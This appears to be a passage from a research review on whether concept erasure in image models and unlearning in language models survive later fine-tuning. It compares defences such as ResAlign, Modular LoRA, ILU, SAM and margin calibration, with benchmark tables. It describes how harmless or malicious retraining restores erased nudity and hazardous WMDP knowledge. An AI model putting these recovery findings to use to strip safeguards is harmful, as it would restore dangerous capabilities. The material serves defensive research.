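A developer can't know how users will fine-tune a model, so ResAlign varies the fine-tuning it simulates. It draws learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and step counts between 5 and 30. It also switches between full fine-tuning and LoRA, between two optimisers, and between two training losses. The images vary too, and include both harmless and sexual ones.

This variety accounts for most of the method's success. The table shows the nudity rate after later training on DreamBench++, a dataset for teaching models new subjects, as Li, Gu and colleagues added each part of the method:

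| Version | Nudity after later training | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated fine-tuning | 22.7% | 18.24 |
| Simulation without variation | 18.3% | 18.07 |
| Varied pictures | 3.2% | 18.35 |
| Varied pictures and settings | 1.9% | 18.18 |

A model trained to resist only LoRA fine-tuning produced nudity in 4.5% of images after later LoRA fine-tuning, but in 9.6% after full fine-tuning. With training to resist both, the rates were 5.1% after LoRA and 3.0% after full fine-tuning.

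Li, Gu and colleagues also offer a theory. If later training shifts the weights at random, with an average shift of zero, the expected rise in L_harm is about

(σ² / 2d) · Tr(∇²L_harm)

where σ is the size of the shift, d the number of weights, and the trace adds up the curvature of L_harm in every direction. On this account, ResAlign finds a flat region where small shifts do little harm. However, Kim, Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that later training pushes the weights back in a particular direction. The average shift is then not zero, and the slope of L_harm matters as well as its curvature. A small trace doesn't guarantee flatness either, since curvatures of 10 and −10 add up to zero. Li, Gu and colleagues acknowledge this last point and present the theory as a qualitative explanation.

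### ResAlign's results and price

In the main test, Li, Gu and colleagues fully fine-tuned each erased model for 200 steps and then ran the 931 sexual prompts from I2P. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 36% of them. ResAlign's rate was 0.1% before fine-tuning, 1.9% after training on DreamBench++, and 6.9% after training on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and pictures from real users. ESD's rates were 6.8%, 16.6% and 22.1%, respectively.

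The publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that it contains no harmful images. Li, Gu and colleagues also describe their DiffusionDB sample as harmless but mention no certification, so suggestive pictures in it could explain part of the larger rise. ResAlign's training also used other material from DiffusionDB. That overlap can't explain its advantage on DreamBench++, which wasn't a source of its training prompts.

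ResAlign's advantage appears smaller when measured with a second classifier on 200 different prompts. That classifier flagged 5.5% of ResAlign's images and 8.2% of ESD's after both models were trained on DiffusionDB, compared with 18.5% for the unedited model.

ResAlign held up well under common ways of customising a model. After LoRA training on Pokémon pictures, a model edited with ResAlign produced nudity for 0.3% of prompts, compared with 32.7% for an unedited model with the same training. The edited model learned new material almost as well as the unedited one. Its DINO score, which measures visual similarity to the training pictures, was 0.861 for a particular dog and 0.433 for Pokémon, compared with 0.876 and 0.455 for the unedited model. For artistic styles, the edited model scored higher.

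When the fine-tuning images were sexual, nudity increased under every method, though less under ResAlign. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resistance to such training very difficult, if not impossible, because a diffusion model can always learn the content as something new.

ResAlign took 58 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 14 for ESD, and used about twice as much memory on average. Its memory use peaked at 56 gigabytes, more than most consumer cards have. FID rose from 16.90 to 18.18, while the CLIP score barely changed.

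The model also often responds to requests for sexual content with images distorted by wavy mosaics or muscle-like deformations, and it can do the same for innocent prompts that resemble the erased ones. Li, Gu and colleagues warn that some of these patterns could distress people with a fear of clustered holes. The distortions occur because the reversed training loss steers the model away from the erased content without training it to produce a replacement.

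Developers can use a gentler erasure loss inside ResAlign. With ESD's loss, the nudity rate was 6.1% at release and 11.8% after LoRA training on DiffusionDB. With Concept Ablation's loss, the rates were 12.3% and 16.7%. In both cases, later training undid just under a fifth of the erasure, about the same share that full fine-tuning undid in the standard version. The gentler losses therefore seem to weaken the initial erasure much more than its durability.

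### Detaching the safety adapter

Modular LoRA avoids simulating anything. The developer detaches the erasure LoRA, ΔW_safe, while a new LoRA, ΔW_ft*, trains on the original weights W0, and then adds both:

W* = W0 + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft*

With ESD as the erasure method, an average of 6.1% of images showed exposed body parts after training on the three harmless cartoon sets, against 17.1% for an ordinary LoRA. Kim, Choi and colleagues give the results for each set:

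| Training set | Ordinary LoRA | Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Naruto | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| Danbooru | 25.3% | 8.5% |

The nudity rate was 4.5% before the Pokémon LoRA training, so that training reduced it. Van Gogh's style did not return either. CLIP similarity to his paintings was 0.171 after erasure and averaged 0.165 after later training, compared with 0.199 for an ordinary LoRA.

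Adding two separately trained LoRAs could spoil what the new one has learned. In a DreamBooth test, the modular version matched the training pictures slightly better than full fine-tuning (0.735 against 0.731) and the prompts slightly worse (0.238 against 0.240). The comparison shows little damage to customisation, but it doesn't include an ordinary LoRA or measure the quality of unrelated pictures.

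A more serious objection is that the method needs the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, who must start from the unedited weights and put the safety adapter back afterwards. Anyone who downloads both parts can leave the adapter out deliberately or simply forget it. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights before release, users can't detach it for training.

Modular LoRA therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, one of the two situations Kim, Choi and colleagues had in mind. The company can keep the unedited weights, train on the customer's pictures and return only the combined model's outputs.

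The same arrangement allows other repairs. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that a provider of language models can reapply its unlearning update with little compute after a customer's fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues report that the text encoder they edited with HiRM also works when attached to image models that users have customised with LoRA. The LoRA training can't undo the encoder's erasure because the encoder is attached afterwards.

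### Making unwanted training fail

A company that releases its model's weights can't rely on users to cooperate, so some methods try to make the model hard to retrain. Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed one, LCFDSD, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (2024). It trains the model to place harmful and clean images farther apart in its latent space. The aim is for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities while learning new ones, to hinder anyone who trains the model on harmful images.

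Pan and colleagues report that their models resisted malicious fine-tuning and still generated harmless images well. Li, Gu and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the published code. The two variants had FIDs of 47.21 and 31.69, compared with 16.90 for the unedited model. After training on DiffusionDB, the variant with stronger erasure also produced nudity for 24.7% of prompts. That variant started from ESD-edited weights, and ESD alone reached 22.1%, so in this test the training added to ESD damaged the images without making the erasure last longer.

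This test used mostly harmless images, whereas Pan and colleagues designed the method against harmful ones. A defence that works by separating the two kinds may do little when all the later images are harmless. That could explain the weak durability but not the loss of quality, which Li, Gu and colleagues measured before any later training.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method intended to damage a model if someone retrains it to restore an erased concept. According to Li, Gu and colleagues, the method weakens the gradients that would restore the concept and makes them oppose the gradients for harmless abilities, so a step towards the concept also makes the model worse at ordinary pictures.

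Aladawi and colleagues object that this self-destruction happens whether the training is malicious or legitimate. The method also takes a lot of computing time. They estimate about two hours on a large graphics card, while Li, Gu and colleagues measured just over twelve.

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) try to limit damage to safe content. One part of the training disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful concepts, and the other preserves performance on safe data. They report that this makes harmful concepts much harder to relearn while maintaining the quality of safe images.

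Researchers call such defences immunization. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that protection weakened substantially, and sometimes disappeared, when the later training differed from the kind the defender had simulated. GIFT and ResAlign were not among the four. The result supports varying the simulations, as ResAlign does, but is also a reason to wait for an independent test before relying on ResAlign's figures.

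### Hardening a finished erasure

Aladawi and colleagues' own method from 2026, projected gradient unlearning, works on a model that has already lost the concept:

1. The developer chooses harmless things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and records the inputs that reach each layer while the model processes them.
2. For each layer, an eigenvalue calculation finds the main directions of those inputs, enough to account for a chosen share of their total variation (usually 70%).
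3. The model trains for another 100 steps. Before each step, the method removes the part of the gradient that lies along those directions.

If the main direction for a layer is (1, 0) and the gradient for one row of its weights is (3, 2), the projected gradient is (0, 2). Updating the row with this gradient doesn't change its response to an input of (1, 0).

In an ESD-u model with Van Gogh's style erased, this method kept the style from returning at any of the later checkpoints. The highest classifier rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just below the 30% that Aladawi and colleagues count as a return. Golf balls still returned, but at checkpoint 4 instead of 1. Using other sports balls as the related objects delayed their return only to checkpoint 2, so visual similarity seems to matter more than belonging to the same category. Golf balls erased with ESD-x returned at checkpoint 4 with or without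 the method.

The hardening takes about six minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory, far less than Meta-Unlearning. In Aladawi and colleagues' algorithm, the projection applies only to the 100 hardening steps, and a user who trains the model afterwards will use ordinary gradients. This weakens their explanation for the method's success, which is that the projection guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. The projection does protect the model's response to pearls and eggs.

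For ESD models, the hardening steps also continue the erasure training, which could itself make the erasure last longer. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would test this. Van Gogh's style returned at checkpoint 8 when the projection covered only 30% of the variation, which is some indirect evidence that the projection helps, but the same happened when it covered 90%.

### Keeping the concept out of the training data

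A model that never learned the concept should have nothing for harmless training to bring back, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats such a model as the ideal for language models. ResAlign and Modular LoRA are meant to achieve the same result without retraining from scratch.

ResAlign needed about one GPU-hour, while training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000. Pan and colleagues state that malicious fine-tuning can make a model produce harmful images even if its developers filtered its training data.

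Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a poor example of the ideal, since its training-data filter let some nudity through. When Li, Gu and colleagues applied ResAlign to it and then fine-tuned it with LoRA, the nudity rate was 3.1% after training on DreamBench++ and 7.8% after DiffusionDB. With ResAlign applied to the unfiltered version 1.4, the same kind of training gave at most 1.8% and 6.9% across several learning rates. Starting from filtered data therefore brought no visible benefit, although ResAlign's settings may have suited the older model better. A fairer test would compare a model trained on thoroughly filtered data with one that had the concept erased, after fine-tuning both on the same harmless pictures.

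### Resistance to altered prompts is a different property

Papers on erasure often call a method "robust" when it withstands unusual prompts. *VisualErase* notes that these defences work with prompts or text vectors related to the erased concept. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) broadens the test to learned text vectors and to starting noise derived from an image, but these inputs also leave the model's weights unchanged.

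Robustness to prompt-based attacks may be a poor guide to how well a method survives later training. Under the strongest of three such attacks, AdvUnlearn failed for 24.6% of prompts, compared with 33.9% for ResAlign and 83.1% for ESD. After training on DiffusionDB, however, AdvUnlearn produced nudity for 29.8% of prompts, more than ESD did.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages AdvUnlearn, because many users train only the U-Net, whereas Li, Gu and colleagues included AdvUnlearn's text encoder in the later training to test the worst case. They did the same with Receler's adapters, and its nudity rate rose from 6.3% to 18.3%, although Aladawi and colleagues had found Receler very durable for Van Gogh's style and golf balls.

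### Erasure, durability and quality side by side

Li, Gu and colleagues provide the best available comparison, using the same model, prompts and later training throughout. It includes SafeGen, which trains self-attention layers to blur sexual images, and IMMA, an immunization method originally meant to stop people from teaching a model new concepts. The recovered share is for DiffusionDB.

| Method | Nudity after erasure | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | Recovered share | FID | CLIP score |
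|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.0% | – | – | – | 16.90 | 31.17 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 52% | 16.88 | 30.26 |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 89% | 17.11 | 31.11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 82% | 18.31 | 29.01 |
| LCFDSD, first variant | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 60% | 47.21 | 30.09 |
| LCFDSD, second variant | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 57% | 31.69 | 30.72 |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% | 23% | – | – |
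| IMMA | – | 7.5% | 13.2% | – | – | – |
| Meta-Unlearning | – | 11.3% | 15.2% | – | – | – |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 19% | 18.18 | 31.03 |

ResAlign has the lowest nudity rate at every stage. It also beats AdvUnlearn and both LCFDSD variants on FID and CLIP score, though its FID lead over AdvUnlearn is negligible. ESD and SafeGen have better FIDs than ResAlign.

The rows for ESD, SafeGen and ResAlign are the fairest to compare. IMMA and Meta-Unlearning have no scores for initial erasure or quality, and both are designed mainly to resist deliberate retraining. All the figures concern sexual content. ResAlign's designers produced them using the other methods' published models or default settings.

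Modular LoRA is not in the table because Kim, Choi and colleagues tested it with different prompts and training images. On average, later training undid about 3% of its erasure of nudity, a smaller share than for ResAlign on either dataset. But that result depends on the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model, which ResAlign doesn't need.

RECE surprisingly ended with slightly less nudity than IMMA and clearly less than Meta-Unlearning, even though it has no special protection against fine-tuning. UCE, another closed-form edit, was also durable in the celebrity experiments. RECE barely changed FID in the tests of PAIR, but it did poorly against inputs found by search in the audit by Lu and colleagues.

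The evidence suggests that erasure can be made to resist later training with little further loss of quality. Adding the simulated fine-tuning to ResAlign cut the nudity rate after DreamBench++ from 22.7% to 1.9% and left FID almost unchanged, at 18.24 and 18.18. The loss of quality came from the underlying erasure and would have occurred without any protection against fine-tuning. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) expresses the common view that robust erasure often makes a model less useful, but it is referring to robustness against altered prompts. AdvUnlearn, which has the lowest CLIP score in the table, fits that description.

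Making erasure durable may still damage concepts close to the erased one. Li, Gu and colleagues measured FID on COCO captions, which is a weak test of such concepts. They also saw the model distort some harmless pictures that resembled nudity. Comparing generated images of swimwear, classical sculpture and medical drawings with and without the simulated fine-tuning would show whether durability adds to this damage.

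## The same question in language models

Fine-tuning can stop a language model from answering a question in two ways. It can teach the model to refuse, which leaves the answer in the weights, or it can damage the knowledge that the answer depends on. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken refusals. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the return of unlearned knowledge as part of the same wider weakness.

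Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself. Multiple-choice tests help distinguish lost knowledge from refusal, because researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers even if it would refuse to write any of them. A low score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, since the model may have learned to avoid the right answer.

Most of the experiments use one of these benchmarks:

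- WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) asks multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.
- TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses invented authors. A model first learns facts about all of them and then has to forget some. Because the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can also train a reference model that never saw the forgotten ones.
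- MUSE asks a model to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. It measures how much of the text the model can repeat word for word and how well it answers questions about the content.

To check for collateral loss, researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that also has four answers per question.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training raises the probability π_θ(x) that a model gives to a text x. Gradient ascent lowers this probability for the texts to forget, while a retain term continues ordinary training on texts to keep. Training minimises

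loss = E_forget[log π_θ(x)] − λ · E_retain[log π_θ(x)]

where E is an average over the texts and λ sets the weight of the retain term. The first term has no lower limit. The logarithm is −4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 for 0.0001, so the model can always improve its score by making the forgotten texts even less likely. If training goes on too long, this push ruins the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares the current probability with that of the original model, r = π_θ(x) / π_ref(x), and replaces the first term with the average of

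(2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. NPO therefore damages the model less than gradient ascent, but it also barely lowers a text's probability any further once the model is unlikely to produce it.

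A third method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text matches a random vector, rather than using these probabilities.

### How LoRA carries the update

Any of these losses can train a LoRA instead of the full weights. If g is the gradient for a weight matrix, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηg in one step. A small step on B and A changes it by about

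ΔW = −η (g AᵀA + BBᵀg)

B starts at zero, so the first step is −η g AᵀA and acts only on the input directions in A. With A = (1, 0) and

g = [0.5 2; 1 3]

the first step uses [0.5 0; 1 0] and ignores the second column, which contains the larger numbers. Later steps also adjust A, so the adapter can find better directions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, describe this as a projection of the gradient onto the subspace spanned by rank-r matrices. That subspace contains every matrix, because any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, so a literal projection would leave the gradient unchanged. The formula above supports a weaker claim, that each step does not change anything outside the adapter's current directions.

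LUNE trains a LoRA on replies that contradict the fact to be forgotten, much as an image method redirects a concept to an anchor. For a question about the capital of France, the new reply might be "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". The second reply is an odd choice for removal because the model has to associate France with Paris to deny the connection.

Liu and colleagues report that LUNE is about as effective as full fine-tuning at making a model forget, with roughly a tenth of the computation. By their analysis, each training step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards, so much of the saved time comes from using fewer examples. They also see it as an advantage that the original weights stay frozen and the provider can undo the change. Anyone who has the weights and the adapter can undo it too, unless the developer merges the adapter before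 release.

### Less damage, but less forgetting

Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, in part by using each method to train Llama 2 on 20 billion tokens of code. Afterwards, the model trained with a rank-256 LoRA averaged 0.617 on general tests, compared with 0.545 for the fully fine-tuned model. But the LoRA model had learned less from the code, solving 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens.

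When Biderman and colleagues compared models with equal programming skill, those trained on code with LoRA seemed to have forgotten less than those trained with full fine-tuning. This suggests that slower learning isn't the only reason LoRA does less damage on code. The same wasn't true of long training on mathematical web pages, where models trained with full fine-tuning learned considerably more with almost no extra forgetting.

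The updates from full fine-tuning also had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRAs, even early in training. So full fine-tuning doesn't find low-rank solutions on its own, but Biderman and colleagues point out that such solutions may still exist.

Unlearning experiments show a similar trade-off. *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the researchers behind LUNE, compares full updates with rank-8 LoRA updates on a model with about 7 billion weights. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of targeted answers that the model no longer gave, and the second is the percentage of general performance that it kept. RWKU, which tests real-world facts, and WaterDrum are both unlearning benchmarks.

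| Method | RWKU | WMDP | MUSE | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 84.7 / 91.1 | 82.3 / 90.4 | 79.6 / 89.5 | 83.1 / 91.0 |
| LoRA, one wording | 68.2 / 95.3 | 65.7 / 94.7 | 62.0 / 93.1 | 66.5 / 94.0 |
| LoRA, several wordings | 74.9 / 94.8 | 71.5 / 94.2 | 69.2 / 92.8 | 73.8 / 93.7 |
| R2F | 89.3 / 95.7 | 86.5 / 95.0 | 84.1 / 94.6 | 87.4 / 95.3 |

On every benchmark, LoRA preserved more of the model's general performance but also more of the targeted knowledge. Training on several wordings of each question removed some of that remaining knowledge with little downside, so part of LoRA's weakness came from the training examples.

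R2F, the researchers' own method, did better on both measures. It calculates gradients only for a LoRA, using several wordings, and a small network then predicts the gradient for the full weights. R2F uses that prediction to update the full weights in a single step. Surprisingly, the estimated gradient outperformed the real one. The extra wordings could explain the better forgetting, since they added 6 to 7 points for LoRA and R2F beat the full gradient by only 4 to 5. They don't explain why R2F also kept more general performance, because they slightly reduced it for LoRA. Giving the full-gradient method the same wordings would make the comparison fairer.

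### Harmless training restores hazardous knowledge

These results are for models at release. Wang and colleagues trained unlearned models further on six harmless tasks that do not teach biology, including school mathematics, sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. The accuracy after fine-tuning is an average over the six tasks and three stages of training.

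| Method | After unlearning | After harmless fine-tuning | Recovered share | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64% | 63% | – | 58.2% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 81% | 57.5% |
| RMU + ILU | 32% | 35% | 9% | 57.6% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 31% | 56.7% |
| NPO + ILU | 44% | 44% | none | 55.5% |

RMU removed twice as much knowledge as NPO, but after later training on harmless data, the RMU model had more of that knowledge than the NPO model. This may be partly because RMU usually edits only three layers, while later training can change all of them.

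On MUSE, NPO cut the model's score for repeating BBC articles word for word from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on a set of common-sense puzzles then raised it to 57.3. The puzzles can't have taught the model the text of those articles, so most of it must have remained in the weights after NPO.

ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

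loss = L_unlearn(θ) + λ · [dL_task(w · θ)/dw at w = 1]²

L_task is the loss on a harmless task, and w is a dummy number that scales the model's output. The penalty is zero when slightly raising or lowering w wouldn't improve the model on the task. It is meant to make training on the task less likely to disturb the unlearned state.

The penalty constrains much less than this suggests. If the model's outputs are (1, 1) and the gradient with respect to them is (2, −2), the derivative with respect to w is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the penalty vanishes even though training would still change both outputs. The case for ILU therefore rests on experiments.

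Wang and colleagues compared the direction in which unlearning moved the weights with the direction in which later fine-tuning moved them. The cosine similarity was −0.41 for NPO, so fine-tuning moved the weights partly back. For ILU it was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning direction.

ILU resisted all six kinds of fine-tuning with only the mathematics task in its penalty, and using three tasks gave no further benefit. The models could still learn the new tasks about as well as before.

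ILU adds a moderate amount of computing time. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, NPO took 15 minutes and ILU took 118. TAR, which simulates later training during unlearning as ResAlign does for images, took about five days. ILU and TAR were almost equally durable. After later training, accuracy rose from 27% to 30% with ILU, from 28% to 30% with TAR, and from 27% to 39% with NPO alone.

### Flattening the loss

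Relearning is a harder test, because the later training uses some of the forgotten material. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, address it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ)

Here δ is the change to the weights that does most to undo the forgetting, within a distance ρ. For small ρ, the worst-case forget loss is roughly

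L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1, with gradients of size 4 and 0.5. At ρ = 0.1 their worst-case losses are 1.4 and 1.05, so the second is better under SAM's objective. SAM protects only against changes up to size ρ, and later training can move the weights much farther. A larger ρ would cover larger changes, but Fan and colleagues found that it weakened the unlearning.

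They used the same Zephyr model and biology questions as Wang and colleagues. NPO reduced accuracy to 26%, close to guessing. Relearning on the largest sample of forgotten material raised it to 63%, almost the level of the unedited model. Adding SAM to NPO also gave 26% after unlearning, but accuracy then rose to 55%. SAM helped more when the relearning used less of the forgotten material. After repeated training on the smallest sample, accuracy was 41% with SAM and 63% with NPO alone.

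NPO greatly reduced general knowledge even without SAM. MMLU accuracy was 44% after NPO alone and 42% with SAM, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 58% for the unedited model. Their own version of NPO kept almost all of this general knowledge but left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 48%. The same method can therefore appear to remove more hazardous knowledge or preserve more general knowledge, depending on its settings.

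Wang and colleagues found that SAM defended against relearning better than ILU did. Accuracy for RMU rose from 34% to 40% with SAM, from 32% to 46% with ILU, and from 32% to 64% with neither. ILU's penalty, which is built around harmless tasks, gave some protection against training on the forgotten material, but clearly less than against harmless training.

With SAM, the unlearning also held up against prompts designed to bring the knowledge back. Image models often resisted either such prompts or later training but not both, as AdvUnlearn showed. Flattening the loss may help with both, but SAM did less well in later tests.

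### Which parts of the model's activity change

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why knowledge returns quickly. They recorded a Llama model's internal activity on the texts to be forgotten and calculated its principal components, the directions along which the activity varies. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

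Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning reversed these changes most easily, often by more than 90%. A simplified mathematical model predicts this pattern. If σ² is the variance along a component and T the amount of relearning, the recovered part is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. With cT = 0.03, a component with a variance of 100 recovers by 95% and a component with a variance of 1 by 3%. Dominant components are shared by many texts, so almost any related text can restore them.

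The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activity before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss acts on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues added it to two methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward layers, where researchers believe models store many facts, to produce outputs at right angles to the original ones. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients.

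Their test design answers an objection that applies to many relearning experiments. They divided the forgotten questions into two groups with as little shared information as possible, unlearned both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. A rise in accuracy is then unlikely to come from newly learned facts. These are the results for WMDP's biology questions:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
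|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The best version kept accuracy near 25% after relearning and lost less than one point of general knowledge. Most of this improvement came from CIR. MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by only about one point, and adding it to CIR lowered accuracy by another three. MCU helped more on the cybersecurity questions, where adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%.

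The weak result for MCU alone suggests that where a method removes the dominant components matters a good deal. It doesn't refute the account of dominant components, since CIR also avoids them. The number of components removed matters too. When Xiao and colleagues removed only two on the biology questions, accuracy after relearning was 36.7%, worse than with no MCU at all. Removing four gave 24.3%. They also tried SAM and found its benefits small and inconsistent.

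### Pushing past the point where NPO stops

Another explanation concerns the fading push in NPO. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured a margin for each forgotten answer on TOFU:

margin = log p(right token) − log p(most likely wrong token)

If the right token has a probability of 0.2 and the most likely wrong token has 0.5, the margin is log 0.4 = −0.92. They calculated the margin at the point in each answer where the model was least certain, for 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama model. In 41 of the 42 cases, it stayed above that of the reference model, which had never been trained on the authors to be forgotten. The model in the remaining case had also lost its general abilities.

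Yin and colleagues' explanation is that NPO and similar losses stop lowering an answer's probability once it has become unlikely, while the retain term keeps that probability from falling further because questions about other authors use similar words. Their proof assumes that the retain term keeps the odds of the right answer above a certain minimum, which is most of what the proof needs to show. Their measurements are more convincing because the odds were high enough to support the conclusion without that assumption in 34 of the 42 cases.

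Margin calibration adds a loss that keeps pushing. For each token, it is

(1/κ) · log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

where m is the model's margin, m_ref the reference model's, and κ = 5. The slope of this loss is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the reference, 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.007 when it is 1 below. Another term keeps the model's replies to ordinary instructions close to the reference model's. The method trains a LoRA of rank 32 on a model that has already gone through unlearning.

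The table shows some of the results for the smallest model, which has 1 billion weights. In each cell, the first figure is without margin calibration and the second is with it. The forget score averages four measures of how well the model still gives the answers it was meant to forget, so lower is better. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the right answer's wording the model reproduces in order.

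| Earlier method | Forget score before relearning | ROUGE-L after relearning | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.296 → 0.041 | 0.348 → 0.246 | 0.300 → 0.211 |
| NPO + ILU | 0.300 → 0.027 | 0.343 → 0.205 | 0.337 → 0.054 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.762 → 0.104 | 0.414 → 0.201 | 0.599 → 0.031 |
| RMU | 0.279 → 0.002 | 0.471 → 0.029 | 0.571 → 0.000 |
| Average of 14 methods | – | 0.41 → 0.18 | 0.44 → 0.11 |

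Margin calibration reduced the return of forgotten answers for every method but made most of the models much less useful. In the extreme case, RMU, the model reproduced almost nothing after relearning but had a utility of zero.

The average loss of utility looks somewhat worse in the table than it was, because different software scored the models with and without margin calibration. With the same software for both, the average fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The score is also a harmonic mean of nine measurements, so one very low value pulls it down sharply. For example, eight values of 0.5 and one of 0.05 give 0.25. General knowledge held up better in larger models, and in those with 3 or 8 billion weights, MMLU accuracy stayed within three points for 11 of the 14 methods. Much of the damage therefore seems to fall close to the forgotten material.

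On MUSE's news articles, ROUGE-L after relearning fell from 0.053 to 0.006. The starting value was so low that the drop adds little to the evidence from TOFU.

The earlier defences did poorly in these tests. ILU was no more durable than plain NPO, and SAM was less durable. But the SAM model had a forget score of 0.762 before relearning, so it had forgotten little, and its high ROUGE-L afterwards reflects weak unlearning more than poor durability. Because ILU had forgotten as much as NPO, its result is better evidence about durability. Wang and colleagues had found that ILU gave some protection against relearning on WMDP, so its benefit may depend on the kind of knowledge or on the settings.

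Margin calibration also raises the question of what counts as removal. On the smallest model, the finished models' margins averaged 30.8 below the reference, a factor of more than ten trillion in the odds. A model that had never learned about an author would not give the right answer such low odds. Statistical tests for detecting training data often identified the forgotten material by its unnaturally low probability. The method may therefore be durable partly because it makes the answers so unlikely that relearning can't fully restore them, while the knowledge stays in the weights.

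### Does a low-rank edit forget less deeply?

Liu and colleagues compared full and LoRA updates and found that a plain LoRA leaves more knowledge in place at release. It is less clear whether the knowledge a LoRA removes returns more easily, because the studies of ILU, SAM and MCU compare loss functions rather than LoRA ranks.

The account of dominant components gives one reason to expect a LoRA edit to be shallow. A LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, and training would probably use them to change the dominant components, since that reduces the loss fastest. Relearning could then reverse the edit quickly. Comparing how each component recovers after unlearning at rank 4, rank 256 and full rank would test this conjecture.

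Margin calibration uses a LoRA to make earlier unlearning more durable, which is evidence against a simple rule that low rank means shallow forgetting. Yin and colleagues chose a rank of 32 in a study of the method's settings, and no variation changed ROUGE-L after relearning by more than 0.04. But they apply the LoRA on top of another method's edit, so the result can't show how deep the forgetting would be with a LoRA alone.

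### How far the comparison with images goes

The clearest similarity between language and image models is that harmless training can bring back what an edit seemed to remove. RMU began well ahead of NPO but ended behind it, and EraseDiff similarly lost almost all of its near-perfect erasure of objects. The explanations also agree in part. The KAIST group suspected that a later LoRA learns the inverse of the safety LoRA, and in NPO models, later training moved the weights partly back towards the original model.

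The evidence on LoRA's side effects is less consistent. Plain LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in R2F's tests, but in PAIR's tests it had worse FID and CLIP scores even when it erased less. The language experiments mostly measure general performance, which can miss damage to closely related knowledge, just as tests on COCO captions can miss damage to related concepts.

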